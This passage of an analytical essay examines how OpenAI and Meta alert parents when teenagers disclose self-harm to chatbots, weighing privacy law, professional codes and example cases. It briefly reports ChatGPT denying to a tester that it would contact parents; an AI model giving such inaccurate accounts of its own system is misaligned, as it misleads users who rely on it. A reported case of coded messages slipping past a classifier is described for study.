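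The second is a weekly topic list, which Meta launched in April 2026 in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and Brazil, with other countries to follow within weeks. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* describes a tab where parents can see the topics their teenager has asked Meta AI about over the past seven days. A topic appears even if the chatbot declined to answer. According to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, the list shows at most ten topics, without the messages or replies, and teenagers can see it too.

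The list is too general to reveal much about self-harm. "Health and Well-being" includes physical health, emotional health, healthcare, and substance use and recovery. When a teenager asks about any one of these, Meta shows the parent the main topic and all its possible subtopics, so questions about a sprained ankle and about feeling hopeless could look the same. In Meta's example, a teenager's question about how to help a friend whose siblings ignore him would appear as "Relationships." The list could still help a parent start a conversation, which Meta says is its purpose, and the teenager knows exactly what the parent knows.

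In July 2026 Meta added alerts for conversations with Meta AI. It built a separate AI system to find chats in which a teenager makes a clear reference to hurting themselves, including subtle references, by which Meta presumably means indirect wording whose meaning is plain in context. A person reviews every flagged chat before Meta sends an alert. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* links this review to its continuing work on detection, which suggests that Meta might reduce the reviewing later if the software improves.

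When a teenager's intent is unclear, Meta will "err on the side of caution and alert the parent." This threshold is lower than that of OpenAI, whose reviewers look for signs of acute distress. A Meta reviewer who cannot tell whether a message was a joke is supposed to alert the parent anyway. Meta acknowledges that this will cause some false alarms and calls it the right starting point. The two policies might differ less in practice than as written, since neither company has published examples of cases where it decided not to alert a parent.

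Meta AI also handles the conversation differently. Meta says the chatbot will not discuss suicide with teenagers and will direct them to help instead. A teenager it turns away may write only one or two messages on the subject, so the software and the reviewer have less to judge. Meta has asked more than 75 clinicians for feedback on the replies, partly to keep the chatbot from ending these conversations too abruptly.

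Meta first offered the alerts in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, to parents who use supervision on Instagram, and planned to offer them to supervising parents everywhere by the end of 2026. It is also building a way to contact emergency services when a conversation suggests that someone, adult or teenager, may be about to take their own life. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and contacted emergency services over 19,000 times in the year before the announcement. A referral might help a teenager whose account has no supervising parent, but only in the most urgent cases.

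The table compares the two systems for conversations about self-harm.

| Step | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Meta (Meta AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | Parent or teenager invites the other; one parent per teenager | Parental supervision on Instagram |
| Detection | Software looks for serious self-harm concerns | Separate AI system looks for references to hurting oneself, including subtle ones |
| Human review | Small team of trained reviewers | A person reviews every flagged chat |
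| When to alert | Signs of acute distress | Signs of possible risk, including ambiguous cases |
| Help for the parent | Crisis lines and other resources | Expert advice on talking to the teenager |
| Channel | Email, text message or push notification | Not specified at launch |
| Time | Target of one hour | No target given at launch |
| Availability | All ChatGPT users since September 2025 | Four countries since July 2026, others due by the end of 2026 |

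### Age prediction

OpenAI relies partly on the age users give when they sign up, but a 14-year-old can easily claim to be 19. So in January 2026 the company began using software that estimates users' ages from their behavior. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) lists the signals as the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use the account and how long it has existed. The software also considers the person's stated age. When it estimates that a user is under 18, OpenAI moves the account to ChatGPT for Teens. Adults moved by mistake can prove their age through an outside verification service.

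The Youth AI Safety Institute tried to trigger this change and failed. Its testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and then behaved like younger teenagers for seven days. During and after school hours, they sent about 1,000 messages in more than 160 chats about middle school homework, puberty, summer camps and needing a ride from their parents. Some told ChatGPT directly that they were 13. The chatbot acknowledged this, but OpenAI never moved the accounts.

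Seven days may not be long enough, because account age is one of the signals. It may also be reasonable for the software not to rely on a single statement, since people type "I'm 13" when joking or writing a story. But these accounts gave many consistent signs over a week. A parent who saw ChatGPT refer to their daughter's age could easily conclude that the teenage protections were on.

Age prediction matters less for parent alerts than for the other protections, because even if OpenAI correctly works out that a user is 15, it still doesn't know who her parents are. But if it wrongly identified a 16-year-old whose account is linked to a parent's as an adult, it would remove the parental controls and stop the alerts, although it would notify the parent.

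### Who gets no alerts

Teenagers without a linked account are probably the largest group, but neither company appears to have published enough to show how large. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky listed several things that outsiders did not know in August 2026, including how many families had linked accounts, how long alerts took and how often OpenAI failed to send an alert when it should have. The October figures on teenage use that Geo News reported cover time spent and break reminders, but not linked accounts or alerts.

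Meta has said that the number of US teenagers enrolled in supervision more than doubled in a year, but it has not given the number. That could mean a rise from 1 percent of teenagers to 3 percent, or from 20 percent to 45 percent. Neither company seems to have published how many alerts it has sent or how many were false alarms.

Experience with social media suggests that take-up may be low. Torney and Radesky write that parental controls on social media do not help most families, because people do not understand them or do not adopt them. The families that do link accounts are also unlikely to be typical. Parents who have read about the lawsuits and have an easy relationship with their teenager can set up a link in a few minutes, but those who see no reason to worry, which was reportedly true of the Habibs, may never look for the setting. A teenager who is hiding suicidal thoughts also has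 a reason to ignore an invitation to link accounts.

In the earlier example of a high school of 1,000 students, perhaps 50 to 60 have seriously considered suicide in the past year and have never told a parent. If ten of them confided in ChatGPT and three of those ten had linked accounts, even a system that never missed a case would reach only three families.

A linked account does not cover all of a teenager's ChatGPT use either. The Star reported at launch that teenagers could still use a basic version without signing in, which would leave OpenAI with no parent to contact. A teenager could also open a second account with an adult's birth date or use an older brother's account. OpenAI tells parents when a teenager unlinks the account, but signing out leaves the link in place, and a parent may take the lack of alerts as good news.

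The alerts do not necessarily cover a company's other products. In an earlier test, Common Sense Media found that OpenAI's video app, Sora, did not alert parents to worrying material.

Each company's alerts cover only its own services. A teenager who discloses suicidal thoughts to Google's Gemini will not trigger an alert from OpenAI or Meta, even if both have a parent's phone number. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) assessed ChatGPT, Meta AI, Gemini and Anthropic's Claude as sources of emotional support and rated the overall risk to teenagers as unacceptable. Character.AI has taken a different approach and closed open-ended chat to minors. A parent who wants to be told about every disclosure would need to know which chatbots their teenager uses, find out whether each company offers alerts, and set up each link separately.

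## Deciding whether a parent should be told at all

OpenAI and Meta both introduced alerts, taking the view that a parent should sometimes learn of a teenager's disclosure. Many parents agree. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), a study of what parents and experts want from companion chatbots, one parent said that if their child wrote a suicidal message, the company should "100% contact me." Larry Magid, who runs an online safety organization and urged Meta to introduce alerts, says in ConnectSafely's *Meta Expands AI Safety Features to Help Protect Teens at Risk* (2026) that teenagers have a right to privacy but that parents need to know if their teenager may be at risk of self-harm.

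Experts in the 2025 study worried that constant parental oversight would make teenagers less open with a chatbot, but they too thought that explicit self-harm or suicidal ideation was a reason to tell a parent. Mathiesen argues in *The Internet, children, and privacy* that parents should not monitor their children's internet use, because children have a right to privacy from their parents. An alert about one dangerous conversation is much narrower than the monitoring Mathiesen objects to, so a person could accept that argument and still favor alerts.

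### The argument for telling a parent

The argument runs as follows:

1. Suicide is a grave harm, and it is irreversible.
2. A teenager in crisis may be unable to weigh that harm properly.
3. A parent can do things for the teenager that a chatbot cannot.
4. Milder steps, such as giving the teenager a helpline number, may not be enough.
5. So the company may tell a parent, even if the teenager objects, provided it reveals no more than the parent needs to know.

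Death is grave and irreversible, but it is an unlikely outcome for most teenagers who mention suicide. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main professional association of US pediatricians, says in *Have a Conversation With Your Patient About Suicide Risk* that many young people have suicidal thoughts, but attempts and deaths are uncommon. The odds of death are low even among people whom clinicians consider to be at high risk. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) quotes Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center, as saying that three or four of every hundred such people will die by suicide over the next couple of years.

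By Litman's estimate, which was not specific to teenagers, 30 or 40 of every 1,000 people at high risk would die. If telling their families prevented one in ten of those deaths, it would save three or four lives, and at least 960 people who would have lived anyway would lose some privacy. Many people would accept this, since a family can usually recover from an unwelcome conversation. But among teenagers with only passing thoughts of suicide, deaths would be much rarer and the loss of privacy would be about the same. The gravity of suicide is therefore a much stronger reason to tell a parent about a plan than about every dark remark. It is also a less direct reason to tell a parent about self-harm without a wish to die, where the main concern is the higher risk of a later suicide attempt.

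Most parents can do more than a chatbot. A father can sit with his daughter through the night, put dangerous things out of her reach, and drive her to a hospital, while ChatGPT can only suggest these things. However, some parents will do nothing, and a few are themselves the danger. Hospital News' *Navigating confidentiality with suicidal youth* accounts for this in its test for Canadian clinicians, who may break a confidence only if the risk is compelling and telling the parent is a necessary and effective way to reduce it. A clinician who has met the parents can judge whether telling them would be effective, but a chatbot company has to assume that it would be.

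Helplines do have limits. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that advice to call 988, the US crisis line, is not a safety plan. A safety plan is a written list of warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact, and it also covers limiting access to means of suicide. Some people avoid helplines because they fear the police will come or a hospital will hold them against their will. OpenAI's own account of the Raine case, if accurate, shows that repeated referrals can fail. It doesn't show how often they fail, because the families of teenagers who called a helpline and recovered have no reason to sue.

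Milder steps may fail, which is also a reason to try them before contacting a parent. Experts in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* favored offering a helpline after a fleeting mention and contacting a parent after repeated disclosures. A company could also go further than giving a phone number by using what clinicians call a "warm handoff", which connects a patient directly to the next person who will help. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research finding that this works significantly better than an electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety. If ChatGPT could bring a counselor into the conversation, OpenAI would need to contact parents less often. But trying one step after another may be too slow for a teenager who intends to act that night.

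### Paternalism towards minors

The remaining premise, that a teenager in crisis may be unable to weigh the harm, raises a question about paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interfering with people against their will on the grounds that they will be better off. An alert sent for a teenager's own good but over their objection fits this definition, because it takes away their control over who knows. A company that sends an alert mainly to avoid a lawsuit is not acting paternalistically, and it can defend the alert as good for the teenager only if the alert actually helps them.

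The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that society may restrict people's liberty only to prevent harm to others, not for their own good. But he limited this to people "in the maturity of their faculties" and excluded anyone below the legal age of adulthood. He wrote that young people need protection "against their own actions." So a follower of Mill could respect a 30-year-old's wish to keep suicidal thoughts private and still tell the parents of a 17-year-old.

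This is weaker support than it first appears, because Mill relied on a legal age without explaining why someone a week short of it should be treated like a small child. In the same passage he excluded whole societies he considered backward, which shows how easily people in authority can stretch the idea of immaturity to cover anyone they want to govern.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg offered a test that does not depend on age. His "soft paternalism" permits interference only when a harmful choice is not really voluntary. Mill's standard example is a man about to step onto a bridge that he does not know is unsafe. A bystander may hold him back because the man does not want to fall into the river. *On Becoming an Adult* (Franklin-Hall, 2013) reports that Feinberg would set a choice aside if some compulsion drove the person to it or the person did not properly understand what it involved. Severe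 depression or a night of panic could satisfy either condition. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry adds that people who know they are subject to depression might all agree in advance to short-term interventions against suicide, lasting long enough to find out whether they are ill and to try to treat them.

Soft paternalism gives good grounds for trying to stop a suicidal teenager from acting. It less clearly justifies telling a parent, because the teenager has made two choices, one about dying and one about who should know. A 16-year-old may be too depressed to think clearly about her future but still understand how her father reacts to bad news. If she wants secrecy so that nobody can stop her, that choice is part of her choice to die, and the same reason for overriding it applies. If she only wants to avoid a fight at home, someone who respects her judgment might look for another adult to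 tell.

Evidence on how teenagers make decisions supports a similar distinction. In *Teen Pregnancy and Confidentiality*, Ott (2014) cites research suggesting that by about 14 or 15, adolescents make health decisions much as adults do in controlled settings, but may have more difficulty when emotions run high. A boy who calmly mentions that he sometimes wonders what death is like may be quite capable of deciding whom to tell, but a girl typing to a chatbot at one in the morning after a breakup may find that decision harder.

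Franklin-Hall doubts that competence can justify the way societies treat older teenagers. Any test strict enough to exclude most 16-year-olds would also exclude many adults, who take foolish risks and act on impulse too. He argues that a person's stage of life matters in itself, because paternalism early in life interferes less with a person's authorship of that life than the same treatment at 40. Even a 17-year-old with an adult's judgment would then have a weaker claim than an adult to be left alone. His view makes it easy to defend a brief intervention that preserves the rest of a teenager's life. But if one alert goes badly, a teenager may conclude that asking for help is a mistake and avoid it for decades.

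Feinberg also argued that children have a "right to an open future." Millum's *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* explains that Feinberg saw certain adult freedoms as "rights-in-trust," which others must protect until the child is old enough to use them. For example, a two-month-old cannot walk down the street, but anyone who injured the baby's legs would violate that freedom in advance. Suicide would destroy all of these rights, and *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) describes Feinberg's comparison with a trustee, who protects them partly against the child.

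Millum thinks Feinberg's argument fails because respecting autonomy means respecting what autonomous people decide now, so it does not follow that a child who will be autonomous later has a right to the widest possible range of options. This objection is strong in disputes over schooling or religion, but it matters little for suicide. Even the weakest version of the right that Millum considers protects a child's chance to develop an adult's capacities, and a child who dies loses that chance. The right to an open future gives adults a strong reason to keep a teenager alive, but it does not settle whether telling a parent is the best way to do so. Mathiesen, who also cares about the adult the child will become, defends privacy for that reason, arguing that some privacy helps a child learn to be autonomous and to form relationships.

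### Gillick competence and mature minors

Courts have had to decide when a young person's wish for privacy outweighs a parent's wish to know. In the best-known case, Victoria Gillick, a mother of daughters, challenged the legality of an English government policy that let doctors, in unusual cases, give girls under 16 contraceptive advice without their parents' knowledge. She lost, and in the leading House of Lords opinion in *Gillick v. West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority and Anr* (1985), Lord Fraser wrote that parents' rights to control a child exist for the child's benefit, not the parent's. He agreed with an earlier judge that a parent's authority is a "dwindling right," which starts as control and ends as little more than advice.

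Lord Fraser held that a doctor could go ahead without telling the parents if:

- the girl understood the advice
- the doctor could not persuade her to tell her parents or let him tell them
- she was very likely to have sex with or without contraception
- her physical or mental health was likely to suffer without the advice or treatment
- her best interests required it

The phrase "Gillick competence" comes from Lord Scarman's opinion in the same case. He held that a child under 16 can consent to medical treatment once they have enough understanding and intelligence to fully grasp what the treatment involves.

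Another mother, Sue Axon, later argued in the High Court of Justice case *EWHC 37 (Admin)* (2006) that doctors must inform parents before advising under-16s on contraception, sexually transmitted infections or abortion, unless informing them might harm the child. Mr Justice Silber dismissed her claim. He said that a competent young person's right to confidentiality, even from parents, was in tension with the principle that parents are responsible for their child's health and should have the chance to advise and help. He also noted evidence that some young people would not seek advice if they thought their parents would find out.

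A parent alert involves the same two principles, but the *Gillick* conditions fit suicide poorly. Secrecy allowed a girl who wanted contraception to get care without her parents' knowledge, whereas a teenager who wants to keep a suicide plan secret may be asking adults to withhold care. A doctor would struggle to conclude that the teenager's best interests required silence, unless telling the parents would itself put the teenager in danger.

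English law makes a related distinction between consent and refusal. Manson (2015), in *Transitional paternalism*, notes that in many jurisdictions adolescents gain the right to consent to treatment, but doctors may still override their refusal of life-saving treatment. If a similar rule applied to alerts, a company could contact a 15-year-old's parents if she agreed, and sometimes even if she refused. Critics can object that a right only to agree with adults is worth little. Tucker, in *Developing Autonomy and Transitional Paternalism*, defends the imbalance because it includes young people in important decisions that adults would otherwise make without them, which helps them learn to govern themselves. That defense works only if someone asks the teenager, and neither OpenAI nor Meta appears to do so before sending an alert.

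In the United States, the nearest equivalent is the mature minor doctrine, under which courts in some states let a minor who understands a treatment consent to it without a parent. The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted it in *Cardwell v. Bechtol* (1987), a case about a 17-year-old whom an osteopath had treated for back pain. The court presumed that minors aged 14 or over have the capacity to consent unless the evidence shows otherwise. Legislatures have gone further for particular kinds of care, and Ott reports that every state lets minors consent to diagnosis and treatment of sexually transmitted infections.

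These rules generally give privacy to a young person who is seeking treatment, and a professional judges whether the person is mature enough. A company that alerts parents usually has not offered treatment and cannot assess maturity. At best it knows the user's age, a crude substitute. The doctrine therefore gives teenagers a reason to expect more privacy as they grow older, but no clear right to keep suicidal intent from their parents.

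### The argument for confidentiality

The opposing argument can be set out in the same way:

1. Teenagers have a real claim to privacy, and it grows as they mature.
2. Breaking a promise of privacy wrongs a teenager, even when no other harm follows.
3. A teenager has to trust a listener in order to speak honestly and accept help.
4. So a company should keep disclosures private by default.

Medical bodies accept teenagers' claim to privacy. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, says in *0–18 years* that doctors owe children the same duties of confidentiality as they owe adults. The American Academy of Pediatrics (2024) writes that adolescents gain rights over their health care as they become more independent, including the chance to talk to a doctor in confidence.

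The usual reply is that parents have a claim too. The University of Minnesota's *Confidentiality, Privacy, and Privilege with Adolescent Clients*, a chapter in a counseling textbook, states that parents have a right to know about threats to their children's safety. Lord Fraser's reasoning leads to a narrower view. If parental rights exist for the child's benefit, a mother has a claim to be told what her son writes only when her knowing would help him. The two views will usually lead to the same decision when his life is in danger, but to different decisions when a 16-year-old writes to a chatbot about his sexuality or a bad week.

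A company that clearly explains its alerts to parents has not promised teenagers secrecy, but teenagers may reasonably rely on the chatbot's answers. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's test, ChatGPT denied that it would contact the user's parents. A teenager who confided in it because of such a denial would have a fair complaint if it then alerted her parents, even if OpenAI's help pages described the alerts accurately.

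Professionals can also promise too much. The AAP advises pediatricians to tell patients that their conversation will stay private unless someone's "immediate safety is at risk." The same guidance requires pediatricians to notify parents whenever a screening questionnaire or a private conversation reveals suicide risk. A patient who occasionally thinks about death but has no intention of acting could easily believe that her conversation would stay private, and then learn that the pediatrician must tell her parents. A pediatrician could avoid this by giving a fuller warning, though that may lead some patients to say less.

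The practical argument for confidentiality is about trust. Ott warns that an adolescent whose doctor breaks a confidence may be less willing to trust other health professionals. The American Academy of Pediatrics cites studies in which adolescents hesitated to seek care on sensitive matters if they thought a parent would find out. How far this applies to chatbots is a separate question of evidence.

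Supporters of alerts can answer that trust in a chatbot is worth less than trust in a therapist, because a chatbot cannot treat anyone. A teenager may trust ChatGPT enough to talk to it every night for three months, yet be no closer to getting help if nobody else finds out. But those conversations might also persuade the teenager to talk to a school counselor. Trust is worth protecting to the extent that the chatbot uses it to encourage teenagers to seek such help, which varies by chatbot and conversation.

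The conclusion that privacy should be the default is compatible with telling a parent when a teenager's life is in danger. Privacy with that exception is called limited confidentiality. Few people on either side want a company to report everything or nothing. They mainly disagree about how serious the danger must be before a parent is told, and about who is fit to judge it.

### What professional codes require

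The professional guidance all includes the exception but sets different thresholds for it. Two British documents use almost the same words. The GMC's *Making decisions* is for doctors, and the DHSC's *Information sharing and suicide prevention* (2021) is an agreement between the health department for England and several professional bodies on how to share information about suicide risk. The table compares them with the North American guidance.

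| Guidance | When a professional should tell someone | Who should hear |
|---|---|---|
| AAP | When screening or a private conversation reveals suicide risk | Parents or caregivers |
| University of Minnesota | When counseling reveals a threat to safety, including self-harm and suicidal ideation | Parents |
| Hospital News | When the risk is compelling and telling is a necessary and effective way to reduce it | Parents |
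| GMC | When it is necessary to protect the young person from a risk of death or serious harm | An appropriate person or authority |
| DHSC | When it is necessary to protect the young person from a risk of death or serious harm | An appropriate person or authority, which may include family and friends |

The American Academy of Pediatrics sets the lowest threshold for telling parents. Its one-page summary, *Talking About Suicide Risk With Patients and Families*, calls it "critical" to inform them once a clinician has detected a risk. The British bodies ask whether telling someone is necessary, and do not assume that person will be a parent. A British doctor could therefore decide to tell nobody about a patient's passing thoughts of self-harm if a good safety plan and an appointment the following week seemed sufficient. The General Medical Council requires the doctor to weigh each case and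 record the reasons for telling or not telling someone.

Being competent to make medical decisions does not always let a teenager keep information from her parents. The GMC writes that the capacity to consent depends more on understanding than on age, and that doctors can presume it at 16. Medical Protection, which advises doctors on legal matters, applies *Gillick* competence to the sharing of information and puts the usual age of competence at 12 or 13. But it tells doctors to override a competent young person's refusal when necessary to prevent serious harm. So a competent 15-year-old can decide whether her parents learn about most of her medical care, but she can't stop a doctor from telling them about a serious plan to end her life.

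Adults have more control over whether their family is told. According to the DHSC, practitioners in England must usually respect an adult's refusal to let them share information about the adult's suicide risk, if the adult has the capacity to decide and endangers nobody else. The DHSC adds that an imminent risk of suicide may cast doubt on that capacity. In an emergency, then, a practitioner might contact the family of a 17-year-old or a 19-year-old. Their age difference matters most when the danger is serious but not immediate.

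### Whether a clinician's rule suits a chatbot company

The rule for when therapists must tell a parent assumes that whoever applies it can do several things a chatbot company can't. This weakens the argument, often made by supporters of alerts, that a company should tell a parent whenever a therapist would have to.

Clinicians assess suicide risk with structured tools such as the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which sorts risk using questions about wishes, plans, intentions and past behavior. Saltz and Leibowicz note that past self-harm and suicide attempts are the strongest predictors of future risk, and that most AI systems have no access to this history. Risk can rise and fall within a single conversation. A reviewer at OpenAI reads an exchange after it has ended and cannot ask the teenager more questions.

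A therapist who tells a parent about a teenager's self-harm can see the teenager again to explain the decision and repair the relationship, while a chatbot company only sends a message and some links.

When a young person fears getting into trouble, the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) advises pediatricians to talk to the parent separately, gauge the parent's reaction and judge whether the parent can keep the child safe. OpenAI and Meta do not describe anything similar.

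Lord Fraser was willing to trust doctors to decide whether to tell a parent partly because their professional body could discipline anyone who abused that discretion. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* says that a licensed professional who gave some of the harmful replies researchers have obtained from chatbots would probably be violating a duty to the patient and risking a malpractice suit. Families can sue a chatbot company, but no licensing board can strike off a reviewer who misjudges a teenager's messages.

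People draw opposite conclusions from these differences. Some say a company should rarely interfere because it knows so little. Others say it should hand the problem over quickly, since there is little it can do itself. They argue that a therapist who keeps a secret goes on caring for the patient, while a company that keeps one may leave the teenager with no help.

Each conclusion is right about a different kind of case. When the signs are ambiguous, the main difficulty is assessing the risk, and a company is poorly placed to decide that a parent needs to know. When a teenager has described a plan and a date, the risk is easier to assess, and the company's inability to help matters more than the difficulty of assessment. A rule for companies should therefore probably be more cautious than the AAP's about telling parents of passing thoughts, and at least as firm about telling them of explicit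 plans.

A chatbot company may also be more like a swim coach than a therapist. Some suicide prevention programs train ordinary people as "gatekeepers" to ask whether someone is thinking of suicide, persuade the person to accept help and refer them to someone who can give it. Saltz and Leibowicz report that one person they consulted asked whether chatbots could play this role. A coach who hears that a swimmer plans to kill herself does not need a diagnosis to know to tell another adult. But the coach would talk to her first, and would probably know something about her family. The comparison supports telling someone in a serious case, but it also suggests that the chatbot should ask about suicide and try to persuade the teenager to accept help before the company tells anyone without the teenager's agreement.

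### Consent when the accounts are linked

A company might argue that alerting parents doesn't betray the teenager, because the teenager agreed to alerts when the accounts were linked. Clinicians use a similar defense. Hospital News recommends discussing the limits of confidentiality at the start of treatment, so that patients know what may happen and can agree to it.

The defense is sound if the teenager understood the arrangement and was free to refuse, but both conditions are doubtful. A 14-year-old who wants help with algebra may accept an invitation to link accounts in September without reading the explanation, then disclose suicidal thoughts the following March. A parent may also make linking a condition of using ChatGPT, and may want to know why if the teenager later unlinks the accounts.

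The University of Minnesota's textbook chapter sets out six positions for counselors, from complete confidentiality to none. Under "limited confidentiality," the young person consents to certain disclosures and has some say in how they happen. Under "forced informed confidentiality," the counselor announces that safety information will go to the parents, and the young person has no say. Parent alerts look more like forced informed confidentiality. For a teenager who never understood the warning, they come close to the last position, in which the counselor guarantees no confidentiality.

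Consent at sign-up also answers only the complaint that the company broke its word. It cannot show that an alert will help, and a teenager who remembers the warning may say nothing. The argument that any reasonable teenager would agree to protection from suicide may justify the intervention, but a teenager can still feel betrayed by an alert she would have accepted had she been more reasonable. A company would have a better answer if it explained the alerts in plain words when the accounts were linked and again when a conversation turned to self-harm.

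### Three cases

A 13-year-old girl tells a chatbot how and when she intends to end her life, and asks it to keep this secret. The argument for telling a parent is very strong here, because she is young and in distress, and she could die while the company waits to see whether she calls a helpline. If she turns out to have been writing a story, the false alarm will have upset her parents only briefly. People who favor confidentiality by default should also accept telling in this case, since that default needs some exceptions and it is hard to think of a clearer one. She may be competent by Medical Protection's standard, but the risk of serious harm overrides her refusal. The company should tell a parent unless there is reason to think that the parent is the danger, in which case it should look for another adult or an emergency service.

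**A 17-year-old with passing thoughts who is already in therapy.** A boy writes that he sometimes wishes he would not wake up, that he would never do anything about it, and that he sees a therapist every week. His claim to privacy is close to an adult's, and nothing suggests that he cannot weigh his situation. A trained therapist is already assessing him and may have decided, for good reasons, not to involve his parents. An alert could undo the therapist's work. The obvious milder step is for the chatbot to encourage him to tell his therapist what he wrote.

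The company cannot check what the boy says. He may have invented the therapist to end the conversation, or he may see a real one every week and never mention these thoughts. But if the company contacted parents whenever it could not verify a reassuring detail, it would contact them in almost every case. It should not tell this boy's parents unless he mentions a plan or his messages get much worse.

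**Jordan.** The hardest of the three cases comes from the University of Washington's *Between Confidentiality and Duty to Protect* (2025), a teaching case for health professionals. Jordan is a 16-year-old whose teacher has noticed irritability and missed assignments. At the school health clinic, Jordan tells a clinician about occasional marijuana use and then about sometimes imagining not being around anymore. Jordan has no plan or intention of acting and has made no preparations, but feels overwhelmed by school and conflict at home. Jordan hasn't told any other adult because "they'll freak out." When the clinician explains the limits of confidentiality, Jordan begs her not to tell the parents and says, "I just needed to say it out loud to someone."

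In the case as written, the clinician explains those limits after Jordan has spoken. Jordan therefore never agreed to them, which makes the charge of betrayal stronger than if the warning had come first. But many institutions require staff to notify a guardian of any suicidal ideation, even passive, so the clinician may have little choice.

The University of Washington gives students no answer, but it lists things the clinician could do before contacting the parents:

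- carry out a more thorough risk assessment
- consult a supervisor
- help Jordan choose a trusted adult to involve
- write a safety plan with Jordan
- arrange counseling without telling the parents immediately, if the law allows it

The argument for telling Jordan's parents depends on milder steps being inadequate, so it is weaker here because the clinician has several she has not tried. Jordan also gives a specific reason for wanting privacy, which may be a good one, since the clinician herself worries that the parents will respond harshly. If her institution permits it, she should assess Jordan further, make the plan, and try to get Jordan to agree to tell someone. She can still tell the parents next week if the risk has grown.

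Suppose instead that Jordan had typed the same words to a chatbot. The chatbot could ask about plans, help with a safety plan and suggest a trusted adult. But the company could not consult anyone who knew Jordan, arrange a follow-up appointment or find out whether the parents really would overreact, and it would have to decide without knowing whether Jordan would write again. A single message of this kind probably does not justify an alert, given Jordan's age, the denial of any plan and the stated fear of making things worse. If Jordan came back night after night with the same thoughts, the milder steps would clearly not be working, and the case for telling a parent would be much stronger.

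Someone who worries more about missing a case than about causing a family crisis could reasonably disagree. A reviewer at OpenAI, looking for acute distress, would probably not contact Jordan's parents, but a reviewer at Meta might contact them that night, because Meta's policy is to alert the parent when intent is unclear.

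## Choosing which messages trigger an alert

To set a threshold for alerts, a company has to decide how serious the danger must be and how sure the company must be that the teenager means what they wrote.

### From sadness to a plan with a date

A teenager who writes that school is awful and she cried all afternoon is at the mild end. Most teenagers have afternoons like this, and an alert would reveal something private without giving her parents a danger to act on. Her parents might still want to know, and sadness that lasts for weeks can be a sign of depression. But none of the professional guidance on confidentiality treats sadness alone as a reason to tell a parent.

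It is harder to decide whether self-harm without suicidal intent should trigger an alert. A boy who writes that he hurt himself last night to calm down may not want to die, so an alert is less urgent. However, he is at higher risk of a later suicide attempt, and he may need medical care that a chatbot can't give. The case for an alert is strongest if the injury is serious or he keeps hurting himself. If a teenager stopped two years ago, there is little for a parent to do.

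Passing suicidal thoughts, such as wishing not to wake up, are common and rarely lead to an attempt. An alert after one such message would often go to parents whose child is in no immediate danger. The same wish repeated night after night, as in Jordan's case, would be a much better reason to alert parents.

The argument for an alert is strong once a teenager describes a plan, and strongest if she names a date, says she intends to act or has begun to prepare. A parent then has something specific to prevent and little time to do it. But the word "plan" is broad. In the CDC's 2025 survey, almost as many students reported making a plan as seriously considering suicide, so alerting parents to any plan, however vague, would probably exclude few teenagers who are seriously considering suicide.

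Teenagers do not move through these stages in order. One may go from a breakup to a suicide plan in an evening, while another may self-harm for years without ever wanting to die. The company therefore has to reassess the conversation as new messages arrive, even after it has sent an alert.

### Where parents and experts would draw the line

The interview study *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* gives the most direct evidence of what adults want. The researchers conducted 26 interviews in the United States between May and August 2025. Five were pilot interviews, and the main study included eight parents and 13 experts in developmental psychology. The researchers chose eight extracts from 253 real chat logs donated by 11 Character.AI users aged 13 to 21. Each person in the main study read four extracts, commenting as they went, and then discussed how risky the extracts were and what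 the company should do. Most interviews took two to three hours.

Parents tended to react to single events, so one mention of suicide was enough for them to call a conversation high-risk. Experts paid more attention to how often a subject came up and whether things were getting worse. They did not think ordinary sadness or loneliness justified telling a parent, but they disagreed about how quickly to act on suicidal ideation. One expert wanted any mention of suicide reported, as it would be in counseling, while another would wait for a pattern if the first mention was fleeting. Their view of self-harm is less clear, because the paper sets the threshold at "explicit self-harm" in one passage and repeated self-harm in another.

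Many parents wanted to know about much more, including conversations about sex, drugs, bullying and disturbing characters. One wanted a notification "even if it's the most minor conversation." Another suggested weekly summaries that flagged words such as "suicide," which would be far more specific than Meta's weekly list of topics.

The study is better evidence of people's reasons than of how common each view is, because the sample was small and came from an online recruitment service. The researchers counted parents with a background in psychology as experts, so the disagreement may be partly between people with and without training. A relevant degree was enough to qualify, and some of the experts may never have treated a suicidal teenager. The researchers did not interview any teenagers.

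The researchers suggest that detection software should look for both single events and patterns. This makes sense because a plan with a date is reason enough to act at once, while passing thoughts matter more if they recur. The Youth AI Safety Institute's tests suggest that OpenAI may rely too much on patterns.

### Why detection is hard

"If there's another quiz tomorrow I'm going to kill myself" is almost always a joke. A girl who asks how to help a friend who self-harms may really have one, or she may be testing how the chatbot reacts before she mentions herself.

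Fiction and schoolwork cause similar confusion. A student in Vancouver, Washington, had to go to the principal's office after writing a short story with a mildly violent scene, according to *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. A student in Lawrence, Kansas, said monitoring software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because the essay contained the words "mental health" (Lurye, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, 2025).

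Some teenagers also hide what they mean. For *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who work with vulnerable young people, including social workers and therapists. One said that young people often understate harm to protect themselves, and pull away when someone gives it a name like "abuse."

A user may even write about self-harm in an invented code. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, describe someone who told a mental health app that certain shapes and symbols referred to self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and that colors showed how close the person was to acting. When the person later wrote only in this code, the app's classifier did not flag the messages.

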